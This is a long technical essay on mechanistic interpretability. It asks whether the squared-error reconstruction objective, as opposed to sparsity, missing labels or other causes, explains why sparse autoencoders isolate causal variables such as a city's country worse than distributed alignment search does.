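# Does the reconstruction objective explain why sparse autoencoders miss causal variables in language models?

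## Sparse autoencoders, causal variables and the claim at issue

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model holds one vector per token, called an activation, and uses these vectors to compute the next layer's. An activation usually contains several hundred to several thousand numbers. When the text mentions Paris, the activation at the token "Paris" carries much of the information that later layers need to complete "Paris is in the country of" with "France", "Paris is in the continent of" with "Europe" and "People in Paris speak" with "French". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour, want to know which part of the activation holds which of these facts.

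The single coordinates of the vector, which these researchers call neurons, are a poor answer because one neuron usually helps represent many concepts at once. Researchers have two kinds of method for finding a better one. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions from a large sample of unlabelled activations, and reconstructs each activation from only a few of those directions. In distributed alignment search (DAS), the researcher names a variable, such as the country a city is in, and uses labelled examples to search for the directions that control it. DAS outperforms SAEs in benchmarks that compare the two. One explanation is that SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations, and a good reconstruction may not need the directions that control the model's answers.

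### The sparse autoencoder

Take an activation $h$ with $d$ coordinates. An SAE has an encoder, which turns $h$ into a longer vector $z$ whose entries are mostly zero, and a decoder, which turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat h$. In the baseline version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the two steps are

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

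where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ are what training adjusts. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the model's activation space, and the matching entry of $z$ is the strength with which that direction enters the sum. A direction together with its strength is a latent. For the token "Paris" one might hope to see a few active latents, say one for France and one for Europe, with everything else at zero.

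The number of latents is the SAE's width. It normally exceeds $d$: Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, set it as a chosen multiple of the activation's length, and Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. The number of latents active on a given token is L0. The training loss has one term for accuracy and one for sparsity:

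$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version, and its average over the training data is the reconstruction loss. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the strengths, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. L1 stands in for L0, which is hard to optimise directly, and the substitution has a side effect: it pushes all active strengths towards zero, including those of latents that ought to be on. (Cunningham and colleagues also hold every dictionary direction at a fixed length. Otherwise training could cut the penalty by making directions longer and strengths smaller, with no change in what the SAE rebuilds.)

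Gao and colleagues prefer a variant without the penalty. Their top-k encoder keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$ and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses L0 directly and the loss is the squared error alone. Other encoders have followed, and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares five, using one general loss for all of them, squared error plus an optional sparsity term. None of these losses includes a term for what the model later does with $h$.

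### Swapping part of an activation

A causal variable is part of a hypothesis about the algorithm a model runs. For questions about cities the hypothesis could be that the model looks up country, continent and language separately and then outputs whichever one the prompt calls for. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, write such hypotheses down as small causal models, which predict what should happen to the output when one variable takes a new value. The standard way to check the prediction inside the language model is an interchange intervention:

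1. Run the model on a source text, such as "Tokyo is a large city", and record the activation $h_s$ at the city token in some layer.
2. Run it on a base prompt, "Paris is in the continent of", as far as the same layer, where the activation at the city token is $h_b$.
3. Replace the part of $h_b$ that supposedly holds the continent with the same part of $h_s$, and leave the rest of $h_b$ alone.
4. Let the model finish, and read its answer.

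If the model answers "Asia", that is evidence that the swapped part carries the continent. Repeating the swap with the base prompt "People in Paris speak" tests whether the part carries anything else. If the answer becomes "Japanese", it carries more than the continent.

This leaves open what counts as a part. The simplest choice is a set of neurons, but *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DAS, illustrates the difficulty with a toy network. The network computes the logical AND of two inputs, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its hidden layer holds the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" when the two hidden numbers sum to more than 1.8. For the base input (0, 1) the hidden numbers are −0.34 and 0.94, and for the source input (1, 1) they are 0.60 and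 1.28. If the first neuron held the first input, copying its value from source to base should change the output to "true". But 0.60 + 0.94 is only 1.54, so the network still outputs "false". After the hidden layer is rotated back by 20 degrees, its first coordinate equals the first input, and the same swap gives "true". The hidden layer therefore does encode the first input, but along a direction 20 degrees away from the first neuron's axis.

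DAS finds the angle by training. It rotates the activation with an orthogonal matrix (one that preserves lengths and right angles), swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates back. If the rows of $W$ are the $k$ perpendicular unit directions that span the chosen subspace, the edited activation is

$$h' = (I - W^\top W)\,h_b + W^\top W\,h_s$$

so everything inside the subspace comes from Tokyo and everything outside it from Paris. The label $y$ is the answer that the causal model predicts after the swap, "Asia" in the case above, and the loss is the cross-entropy between the model's output and $y$, which is large when the model gives the predicted answer a low probability. Training changes only $W$. The language model stays frozen. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) restates the assumption behind the method: a suitable transformation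 splits the activation into perpendicular subspaces, one for each variable, plus a remainder with no effect on behaviour.

The learned binary mask is a more modest search. It takes the coordinates as they come and learns which ones to swap:

$$h' = \big(1 - \sigma(m/T)\big)\odot h_b + \sigma(m/T)\odot h_s$$

Here $m$ holds one trainable number per coordinate, $\sigma$ maps each number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The temperature $T$ falls during training, which pushes each mask entry towards 0 or 1. The loss is again cross-entropy against the counterfactual label. In *RAVEL*, a benchmark built on attributes of cities, people, verbs, objects and occupations, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) add an L1 penalty that keeps the mask small.

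A mask over the raw activation is the neuron baseline. The fairest corresponding test of a dictionary is a mask over $z$, the SAE's latents, because the selection procedure is the same and only the units differ. Unlike neurons or DAS, however, the SAE's latents must be decoded back into an activation after the swap, and the decoder returns $\hat h$, which is not quite $h$. Huang and colleagues warn that the larger the reconstruction loss, the less faithful the method is to the model. Cunningham and colleagues avoid much of this problem by adding only the change in the chosen latents to the original activation, with each change multiplied by its latent's direction. The part of the Paris activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct then stays in place, so it still comes from Paris whatever the source of the swapped latents.

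### Scoring a swap

Huang and colleagues score a method on two things at once. Suppose the target attribute is the country. Cause is the share of swaps after which a question about the country gets the source city's answer. Isolation is the share after which questions about the other attributes keep the base city's answer, averaged over those attributes. The disentangle score is the mean of the two:

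$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Isolation})$$

The cheapest conceivable intervention is to swap the whole activation, which is the full-vector baseline. With Paris as base and Tokyo as source it has these effects, if the vector carries all three attributes:

| Question about Paris | Correct answer when the target is country | Answer after a full swap |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Japan | Japan |
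| Continent | Europe | Asia |
| Language | French | Japanese |

Cause is 100%, Isolation is 0%, and the score is 50%. Leaving the activation unchanged also gives a score of 50%, with Cause at 0% and Isolation at 100%. So a method that separates nothing scores near 50%.

Measured values vary around that figure. In Huang and colleagues' tests on Llama2-7B, the full swap scored 40.5% on unseen entities and 39.5% on unseen prompts. In Mueller and colleagues' version, where half the prompts query the target attribute, it averaged 45 to 53% across layers, depending on the model and attribute. Scores are likely to fall on both sides of the figure because the continent answer stays correct by luck when the two cities are on the same continent, and a full swap does not change the answer at a layer where the city token does not carry the attribute.

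Plain DAS trains only for Cause, so Huang and colleagues added a second loss term that penalizes changes to the other attributes, giving multi-task DAS. Even multi-task DAS may not reach 100%, because some attributes depend on each other. A city's country determines its continent, so moving Paris to Japan while keeping it in Europe would describe a city unlike any in the model's training data. The model may not store the two facts separately enough for any swap to change the country alone. Country and language were among the hardest pairs to separate for every supervised method Huang and colleagues tried.

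### The mismatch claim

The mismatch claim is that the reconstruction objective is the main reason SAEs perform worse than supervised subspace search. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) raised an early form of this concern in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, suggesting that SAEs may learn more about the structure of the dataset than about the network's computation. Gao and colleagues concede a version of it too, noting that an autoencoder may fail to model the features that matter most for behaviour as long as some reconstruction error remains. The claim has two parts, and one could be true without the other.

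The first part of the claim is that an SAE uses its limited capacity for directions with high variance, meaning those that are large, frequent or both. Squared error weights each direction by how much it moves the activation on average, but a direction that moves it little can still decide the answer. *Position* (2025) points out that if the encoder and decoder are both linear, with no sparsity, minimising the reconstruction loss gives principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) report the extreme case in real models, where a few enormous activation values can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. A dictionary can then score almost perfectly on reconstruction, explaining 99.96% of the total variance, while missing 33% of the variance outside that direction.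 These figures don't establish that the missing third contains anything like a city's country, but it could.

The second part concerns how an SAE divides up what it does capture. The dictionary may hold one latent for Paris and another for Tokyo, instead of latents for "in France" and "in Europe" that a researcher could change one at a time. Swapping the city latents transfers every attribute together, and the disentangle score falls back towards that of the full vector. Gao and colleagues note in a footnote that, in the limiting case, an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each point its own latent, but would be uninteresting. This part depends on sparsity as much as on squared error. If the activation for Paris were the sum of three attribute directions, three attribute latents and one Paris latent would reconstruct it equally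 well, and only the preference for fewer active latents would favour the Paris latent.

An entity code in a sparse autoencoder may also reflect the model itself, which sometimes stores identities where a researcher expects an abstract property. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned the older language model BERT on sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and DAS found a subspace that behaved perfectly as a variable for whether one word entails the other. A second rotation inside that subspace then split it almost completely into two codes, one for the identity of each word. A dictionary with one latent per word would therefore have described BERT correctly at that layer. The same check on a small network that compares pairs of objects found a real equality variable with no identities inside. For cities, the layer matters too. In Llama2-7B, Isolation for the country subspace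 of multi-task DAS rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. So finding latents for whole cities supports the mismatch claim only where another method can show that the attributes are separable at the same layer.

The two parts should also have different symptoms, at least when the swap leaves the reconstruction error in place. If the dictionary lacks a country direction, the swap does not change the answer, which lowers Cause. If the country is bundled into a latent for Paris, the swap changes more than the country, which lowers Isolation.

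### Two shortfalls and the rival explanations

"SAEs do badly" conflates two results. SAEs score below DAS, and they score no higher than neurons, which are the raw coordinates of the activation, used without a dictionary. The second result is arguably more embarrassing, since SAEs were meant to improve on neurons.

SAEs fall short of both DAS and neurons, and the two shortfalls may have different causes. DAS uses counterfactual labels to build its directions, whereas an SAE's directions are already fixed and the labels only help to choose among them. This difference could explain the whole shortfall against DAS, but it can't explain the shortfall against neurons when a learned mask selects both neurons and latents, because neurons aren't built with labels either. That argument requires the same selection method on both sides. Mueller and colleagues use one mask procedure for neurons and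 latents. Huang and colleagues selected latents with a linear classifier and neurons with a mask, so their neuron comparison mixes the quality of the dictionary with the quality of the selection.

The mismatch claim has five rivals, and they bear on the two shortfalls differently.

The simplest explanation is that DAS scores higher because it is supervised on the same thing the benchmark measures. Some of its score may also come from its search rather than from the model. Geiger and colleagues raised interchange accuracy above chance on an untrained network when its hidden layer was very large relative to the input, but not when the hidden layer was small.

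The sparsity penalty, rather than the squared error, may be why sparse autoencoders miss causal variables. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves, for an idealised case, that L1 decoding suppresses variation over many dimensions, and does so exponentially more strongly as the number of dimensions grows, even when the dictionary is perfect.

Information lost in reconstruction would put SAEs at a disadvantage to both neurons and DAS, which lose none. In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) replaced layer 1 activations with their SAE reconstructions, without any swap. One public SAE cut the model's correct answers about cities to roughly half, while another kept 95% of them. This rival explanation is close to the first part of the mismatch claim, but it holds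 that SAEs are inaccurate everywhere, whereas the mismatch claim holds that the objective makes them lose information about causal variables in particular.

Variables spread over several dimensions are hard for an SAE to capture because each latent has a single direction. For most attributes, Huang and colleagues got better DAS scores from larger subspaces, of 512 or 2,048 dimensions out of 4,096. Many latents could in principle span such a subspace, and Chaudhary and Geiger note that an SAE whose latents did so could match DAS. But a swap changes only the latents that are active on the base or the source, so at most twice L0 latents can contribute.

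Lastly, the model may not use the variable. Mueller and colleagues looked for the "carry the one" step in two-digit addition and had little success with any method, including DAS. They suggest that the model may lack the variable or represent it in a non-linear form that none of their methods could capture. A missing variable lowers every method's score, so it can explain why SAEs score poorly but not why they score lower than other methods.

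## What squared error and sparsity reward in theory

In simple cases, a few lines of algebra show what each part of the loss favours. The two parts cause different failures. Squared error mainly determines which directions a dictionary leaves out, while sparsity mainly determines how it divides up what it keeps.

### The cost of leaving a direction out

Suppose every activation is a sum of perpendicular unit directions $d_i$, each entering with a strength $s_i$ that varies from token to token:

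$$h = \sum_i s_i\, d_i$$

Suppose also that an SAE has a latent for every direction except $d_j$. Through its decoder offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ it can still add a fixed amount $c$ of $d_j$ to every reconstruction. The error along $d_j$ is then $s_j - c$, and its mean square is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s_j - c)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(s_j) + \big(\mathbb{E}[s_j] - c\big)^2$$

Training moves $c$ to the mean strength, which removes the last term. The squared error from omitting a direction is therefore the variance of its strength. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) observed the offset doing this in a toy model with two independent features and an SAE with one latent. The latent learned one feature. The other feature was active 20% of the time at strength 1, and the offset learned that feature's direction with length 0.2, which is the feature's mean strength.

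A direction that is active with probability $p$ at strength $a$ has variance $a^2p(1-p)$. Two such directions can differ enormously:

| Direction | Active | Strength | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50% of tokens | 10 | 25 |
| Weak | 1% of tokens | 1 | 0.0099 |

An SAE with room for only one of these directions lowers its loss about 2,500 times as much by keeping the strong one as by keeping the weak one. Suppose the weak direction decides whether the model answers "Europe" or "Asia", and later layers ignore the strong one. The loss reductions would be the same, because the loss doesn't depend on the model's output. Makelov and colleagues found a related effect in a name-prediction task and called it occlusion. The usual quality score, the share of variance explained, doesn't measure effects on the output either, which is how the dictionaries that Delisle and Tan tested could score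 almost perfectly.

Of the factor of 2,500, strength contributes 100 and frequency about 25. A later calculation shows that making the dictionary wider helps with only one of these disadvantages.

### What an error does to the output

To bring the output in, let $p$ be the model's distribution over the next token and let $e$ be the error that an SAE introduces into the activation. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the error moves that distribution. With no error the divergence is zero, which is its minimum, so its first derivative vanishes there and the leading term is quadratic:

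$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(h)\,\|\,p(h+e)\big) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^\top F e, \qquad F = J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J$$

The matrix $J$ measures how much each token's logit, its score before conversion to a probability, changes as the activation moves. The middle matrix is the Fisher information of the output distribution, which measures how sensitive the distribution is to its logits. Multiplying by $J$ on both sides gives the distribution's sensitivity to the activation instead. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) explains that this $F$ is the exact second derivative of the divergence at zero error because the term containing the network's curvature is multiplied by a gradient that is zero there. According to *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026), the remainder that the formula omits is third order in the length of the error.

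The omitted direction now has a different price. If $F$ is about the same on all tokens, leaving out $d_j$ changes the output by roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(s_j)\; d_j^\top F d_j$$

Squared error depends on the variance but not on the output's sensitivity, $d_j^\top F d_j$. It ranks all possible errors correctly only if $F$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning that the output is equally sensitive in every direction. In the example above, omitting the weak direction does more harm than omitting the strong one once the output is about 2,500 times as sensitive to the weak direction as to the strong one.

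Suppose a model has two possible answers, "Europe" and "Asia", and gives each a probability of 50%. A unit step along the weak direction changes the difference between their logits by 2, while a step along the strong direction changes neither logit. An error of length 5 along the strong direction has a squared error of 25 and a divergence of zero. An error of length 1 along the weak direction has a squared error of 1, but it raises the probability of one answer from 50% to 88%. For an error of this size, the formula slightly overestimates the divergence, giving 0.5 instead of 0.43.

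$F$ is very uneven in GPT-2 Small. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) computed it exactly at four layers for use in steering, which means adding a vector to an activation to change what a model does. At every layer, $F$ differed from the nearest multiple of the identity by more than 97% in relative size. Its eigenvalues, the sensitivities along its own perpendicular axes, fell by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred axes, and its median effective rank was between 2% and 17% of the 768 dimensions. A sensitivity ratio of 2,500 is therefore well within the range found in a real model, though a small one.

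This doesn't show that the directions for country or continent are among the sensitive ones, and other research hasn't shown it either. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the conflict between the SAE's loss and this measure of distance as an objective-metric mismatch, but its experiments don't compute $F$.

Replacing squared error with $e^\top F e$ also has a limitation, because the sensitivity depends on the text. The formula applies to any later token if $J$ refers to that token's logits, but on a page that mentions Paris and never raises its continent, the continent direction may have little effect on any later token. Averaged over ordinary text, $F$ gives weight to directions to the extent that they affect predictions on that text. A researcher may study a variable that the text seldom uses, such as a city's continent, and even a loss based on the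 output would then give that direction little weight.

### Why a latent for Paris is cheaper

The omission cost concerns attributes a dictionary lacks, but a dictionary can also organise the attributes it has in different ways. Suppose the activation for a city is the sum of $k$ perpendicular unit vectors, one for each attribute. For Paris with $k = 3$, these might stand for France, Europe and French. A dictionary can hold the three vectors as separate latents, or it can hold a single Paris latent whose direction is their sum, rescaled to unit length. By Pythagoras, the sum has length $\sqrt{k}$, so the Paris latent must fire at strength $\sqrt{k}$ to reconstruct the activation.

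| Dictionary | Squared error | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per attribute | 0 | $k$ | $k$ |
| One latent per city | 0 | 1 | $\sqrt{k}$ |

The squared errors are equal, so the sparsity term determines which solution has the lower loss. With three attributes, the city latent cuts L0 from 3 to 1 and the L1 penalty from $3\lambda$ to about $1.73\lambda$. The city latent also has the lower L1 penalty when the attributes have unequal strengths, because the sum of several positive numbers exceeds the square root of the sum of their squares.

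A top-k SAE fixes the number of active latents. If this limit is higher than the activation requires, the two dictionaries do equally well. If it is lower, as is normal for a language model, using one latent for Paris instead of three frees two for whatever else the activation contains, which reduces the squared error. The city latent's advantage then appears in the reconstruction loss itself, although the limit on active latents still causes it. An experiment that replaces squared error with another measure of accuracy but keeps the same limit therefore leaves this incentive in place.

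The incentive runs into a limit of its own, which is width. Imagine 5,000 cities that share 150 countries, 6 continents and 80 languages. Attribute latents for all of them take 236 places in the dictionary, and city latents take 5,000. Once the attribute latents are there, adding a latent for a city that makes up a fraction $q$ of all tokens lowers the average penalty by

$$\lambda\, q\,\big(k - \sqrt{k}\big)$$

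For a city that appears once in 10,000 tokens, this is about $0.00013\lambda$. The same latent could instead represent an omitted direction, which would lower the loss by up to that direction's variance. Frequent cities therefore get their own latents first, and obscure ones may never get any. A testable consequence of the mismatch claim is that attributes should be harder to isolate for famous cities than for obscure ones, whose activations the SAE still has to build from shared latents.

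Now swap latents, with Paris as the base, Tokyo as the source and the country as the target:

| Dictionary and swap | Cause | Isolation | Disentangle score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute latents, swap the country latents | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| City latents, swap the Paris and Tokyo latents | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| City latents, swap nothing | 0% | 100% | 50% |

A learned mask can't improve on this because it can only switch whole city latents. Even a dictionary that reconstructs perfectly therefore scores no better than the full-vector baseline. A mixed dictionary might give Paris its own latent but represent Sapporo with separate latents for Japan, Asia and Japanese. Copying the Japan latent from Sapporo then leaves the Paris latent on, so the edited activation contains both France and Japan.

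### Absorption and hedging

The attributes so far have been independent, but a city's country implies its continent. Language models seem to represent such hierarchies by adding vectors. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds on an earlier finding that the vector for a specific concept, such as "corgi", is the vector for the general concept "dog" plus a vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. Similarly, the vector for "in France" would be the vector for "in Europe" plus a vector for what distinguishes France from the rest of Europe.

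Such a hierarchy produces a small-scale version of the city latent, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call feature absorption. The latent for Europe stops firing on French cities, and the latent for France takes over its direction. Their proof uses a parent feature $f_1$ and a child feature $f_2$ that never occurs without it, both of unit length and perpendicular. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption. On an input $f_1 + f_2$ the parent latent fires at strength $1-\delta$, the child latent fires at strength 1 with direction $f_2 + \delta f_1$, and the reconstruction is

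$$(1-\delta)\,f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

The error is zero for every $\delta$, while the L1 penalty on that input falls from $2\lambda$ to $\lambda$ as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1. Part of this reduction comes from lengthening the child's direction, which many SAEs forbid. With both directions held at unit length, the sum of strengths is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which still falls steadily but by a smaller amount, from 2 to about 1.41.

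Training results match the proof. Chanin and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with four latents on four independent features, and it recovered every feature exactly. When they let one feature (the child) occur only together with another (the parent), those two showed absorption and the other two were unaffected. A weaker form of the same pattern still appeared when the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time.

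They found real cases in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. One latent fires on words that begin with S, but not on "short". A latent for the word "short" fires instead, and its direction includes some of the "starts with S" direction. Deleting this latent made the model worse at naming the first letter. Deleting it after removing its "starts with S" component had no significant effect, so the model was relying on the absorbed component. They detected absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones.

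In the Paris and Tokyo swap, absorption leaves both the Europe and Asia latents inactive, so swapping them does nothing and Cause is 0%. If the learned mask swaps the France and Japan latents instead, the continent changes, but so does the country, and Isolation falls. Low Cause is an unreliable sign that a dictionary lacks a variable, because the dictionary can contain the continent direction and reconstruct perfectly even when the latent that seems to represent the continent is inactive.

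The word absorption has a second use that points the other way. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, ask when one shared latent replaces several specific ones. They suppose that $r$ related concepts are active in the same activation, each made of a common parent vector plus its own vector of length $\alpha$. Specific latents reconstruct everything at a sparsity cost of $\lambda r$, with the penalty now on L0. A single parent latent costs $\lambda$ but loses the details, which adds $\alpha^2 r$ to the squared error. The parent is cheaper when

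$$\lambda \geq \frac{\alpha^2 r}{r-1}$$

The threshold is $2\alpha^2$ with two active concepts and approaches $\alpha^2$ with many. With only one active concept it is infinite, so the specific latent is always the better choice. This case normally applies to city tokens, since each names one city. The theorem covers only these two pure strategies. When Zhang and colleagues trained top-k SAEs on synthetic data, the switch occurred within one step of the predicted budget in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, the dictionaries kept the parent alongside the specific directions.

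Squared error can also mix features when the dictionary has no latent for one of them. *Feature Hedging* is named after this effect. Chanin and colleagues trained a single latent on a parent feature and a child feature that accompanied it 20% of the time. The latent learned the parent's direction mixed with about a quarter as much of the child's, whereas a clean solution would contain only the parent's. Squared error alone predicts this mixture almost exactly, because the best single direction for such inputs, their leading principal component, contains 0.236 units of child for each unit of parent. Raising the L1 penalty made no difference because the child never occurs without the parent, so including it doesn't make the latent fire more often.

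Hedging is the best theoretical support for blaming reconstruction for bundled latents as well as missing ones. If a dictionary had a country latent but no language latent, the country latent would carry a little of the language. But the remedy is a wider dictionary. In the same study, an SAE with a latent for each feature recovered the features correctly when they were merely correlated, not hierarchical. On Gemma-2-2B, hedging fell steeply as the SAEs got wider, though every SAE still showed some, including the largest, which had 65,536 latents. However, widening a dictionary also increases absorption.

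### Do low error and more latents solve the problem?

A defender of SAEs can correctly point out that a perfect reconstruction preserves every causal variable, whatever the loss function was, because the rest of the model can't behave differently if $\hat h = h$. But this only addresses the worry about omission, since the city latents above also had zero error.

Nor does an error that is merely small give much protection. The divergence can be as large as half the squared error times the largest eigenvalue of $F$, so one small error may be harmless and another of the same length serious. Gao and colleagues' scaling law, which Zaher and colleagues extend to all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models, also suggests that error doesn't shrink to zero. For a fixed L0 and a dictionary of $n$ latents its form is

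$$L(n) = A\,n^{-\beta} + B$$

where $B$ is a floor that extra width doesn't remove. Most layers have too few SAE sizes to estimate the floor separately, so Zaher and colleagues could fit it at only six layers per model.

A result from actual SAEs is a bigger problem for the mismatch claim. When Gao and colleagues held L0 fixed and varied only the dictionary size, squared error followed a clean power law with the KL divergence that the reconstruction caused. So within one family of SAEs, lowering squared error does help preserve the model's output on average.

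Still, the relation is looser across training methods. Braun and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with ones trained on the model's output, choosing pairs that raised the model's loss by similar amounts. The output-trained SAEs reproduced the directions of the activations much less accurately. Good output therefore doesn't require good reconstruction, and some of the accuracy that squared error rewards is unnecessary. *Gemma Scope* (2024), the paper behind a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, likewise uses the rise in the model's loss as its main measure of fidelity, because unexplained variance doesn't measure an error's downstream effects. Both measures are averages over ordinary text, however, so a dictionary could do well on either while losing an attribute that rarely matters in that text.

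Wider dictionaries are supposed to reach the directions that narrow ones omit, and for rare directions this is plausible, if slow. In the scaling law, halving the part of the loss that width can reduce takes 4 times as many latents if $\beta$ is 0.5, and 1,024 times as many if it is 0.1. For weak directions width may not help at all. Suppose a direction has its own latent and enters an activation with strength $a$. Under the L1 penalty the best strength for the latent minimises

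$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z \quad\Rightarrow\quad z = \max\!\big(0,\; a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\big)$$

If $a$ is below $\lambda/2$, the latent never fires, however many latents the dictionary has. Top-k SAEs have a comparable cutoff, because a weak latent stays off whenever $k$ stronger ones are active.

A weak attribute can get past this cutoff as part of something larger. Suppose Paris is represented by a country vector of strength 1 plus a vector of strength 10 for everything else about the city, and let $\lambda$ be 4. A latent for the country alone would need a strength above 2, so it stays off. A latent for Paris as a whole fires at 8.05 instead of the full 10.05, which preserves 80% of the country signal. The two halves of the mismatch claim reinforce each other here, because the dictionary keeps the country only in a latent that also carries everything else about Paris, and swapping that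 latent can't change the country alone.

Importance alone doesn't determine how strongly a model represents a variable. A signal's effect on a later layer is its strength multiplied by the weight that layer applies to it, so a strength of 1 and a weight of 100 move the logits as much as a strength of 100 and a weight of 1. Models may still tend to represent the variables they depend on strongly, because they store many overlapping directions and a signal that is too faint would get lost in the interference. To the extent that they do, high variance is a fair proxy for importance, which is the remaining defence of squared error.

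The uneven $F$ that Wang and colleagues measured doesn't refute this defence, since the most sensitive directions could also be the ones with the most variance. Settling it takes measurements of variance and sensitivity along the same directions. Their results do suggest where to look. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, two larger models, $F$ was less uneven about three quarters of the way through the network than in the early layers, by a factor of 3 in one model and 40 in the other. If squared error is to blame, it should do more harm in the early and middle layers. (The estimates for the larger models rest on an approximation that keeps only 50 dimensions of $F$.)

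### When sparsity finds the true features

Theorems about sparse coding, the older field from which SAEs come, seem more encouraging. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein proved in 2006 that, under certain conditions, data made from sparse combinations of a fixed set of directions determine those directions uniquely, apart from their order and scale. The conditions include that each data point uses few enough directions and that the data contain several examples of every possible combination of active directions.

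Cities violate the second condition badly. No token names a city in both Japan and Europe, so nothing in the data forces an SAE to treat Japan and Asia as separate. Attributes that combine more freely come closer to meeting the condition. For example, a verb's tense varies almost independently of which verb it is. If failed recovery is the problem, SAEs should separate tense from meaning more easily than country from continent.

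The theorem also assumes that the dictionary has the right number of directions, whereas SAEs usually have an unknown surplus or shortage. With spare latents, sparsity can favour an invented combination even if the true features are independent. Take two features that each occur with probability $p$ at strength 1, such as "red" and "triangle", an example that Chanin and colleagues cite from earlier work. A third latent for "red triangle" lowers the L1 cost from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$ whenever both occur, for an average saving of

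$$\lambda\, p^2\,(2 - \sqrt{2})$$

At $p = 0.05$ this is about $0.0015\lambda$, so the incentive is small but not zero when features are independent. The absorption experiment with four independent features used exactly four latents, which left none to represent a spurious fifth feature. Its exact recovery of the four features is therefore weaker evidence for SAEs on language models than it first appears.

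A 2018 theorem by Locatello and colleagues is often taken to rule out disentanglement, which means recovering the separate factors behind a data set without labels. They proved that for any model with two or more independent factors, infinitely many other sets of factors generate exactly the same data, with every new factor depending on all the old ones. For example, rotating two independent bell-curve variables by 45 degrees leaves the cloud of points looking the same. They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets and found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled ones without labels.

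The theorem proves less about SAEs than this suggests, because it applies to methods that make no assumptions about the factors or the data. An SAE assumes that activations are linear sums of a few directions, and such an assumption can distinguish the true variables from a rotated version of them. For instance, if each of two variables is zero most of the time, the points cluster along the two axes, and a 45-degree rotation is easy to detect. The theorem does show that any success must come from the assumption. For cities, sparsity is a poor guide, because describing them as whole cities is sparser than describing them by their attributes.

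DAS uses counterfactual labels, which remove much of this ambiguity. So part of the gap between sparse autoencoders and DAS might remain under any objective that uses only unlabelled activations, even one much better than squared error.

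## Synthetic tests where the true features are known

No one has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers can't check an SAE's latents against one. In a synthetic test, the researcher invents the true features as a set of directions, adds a few of them together to make each activation, trains an SAE on these activations, and compares its latents with the invented directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. If an SAE reconstructs the activations well but its latents don't match the invented directions, reconstruction is a poor guide to feature recovery, at least on that kind of data.

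### Equal reconstruction, unequal recovery

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with an average of 20 active in each activation. The features were independent. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true number of features and the average number active.

They trained top-k, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. BatchTopK applies the top-k limit to a whole batch, so one activation may use more latents than another. JumpReLU learns a separate firing threshold for each latent. A Matryoshka SAE adds up the losses of several nested dictionaries, so its first latents must reconstruct the activation without the rest.

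In the more realistic of two versions, the most common features were active on about 1 in 16 activations and the rarest on about 1 in 300,000. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but the top-k SAE recovered 43% of the true features while the other three recovered 7 to 9%.

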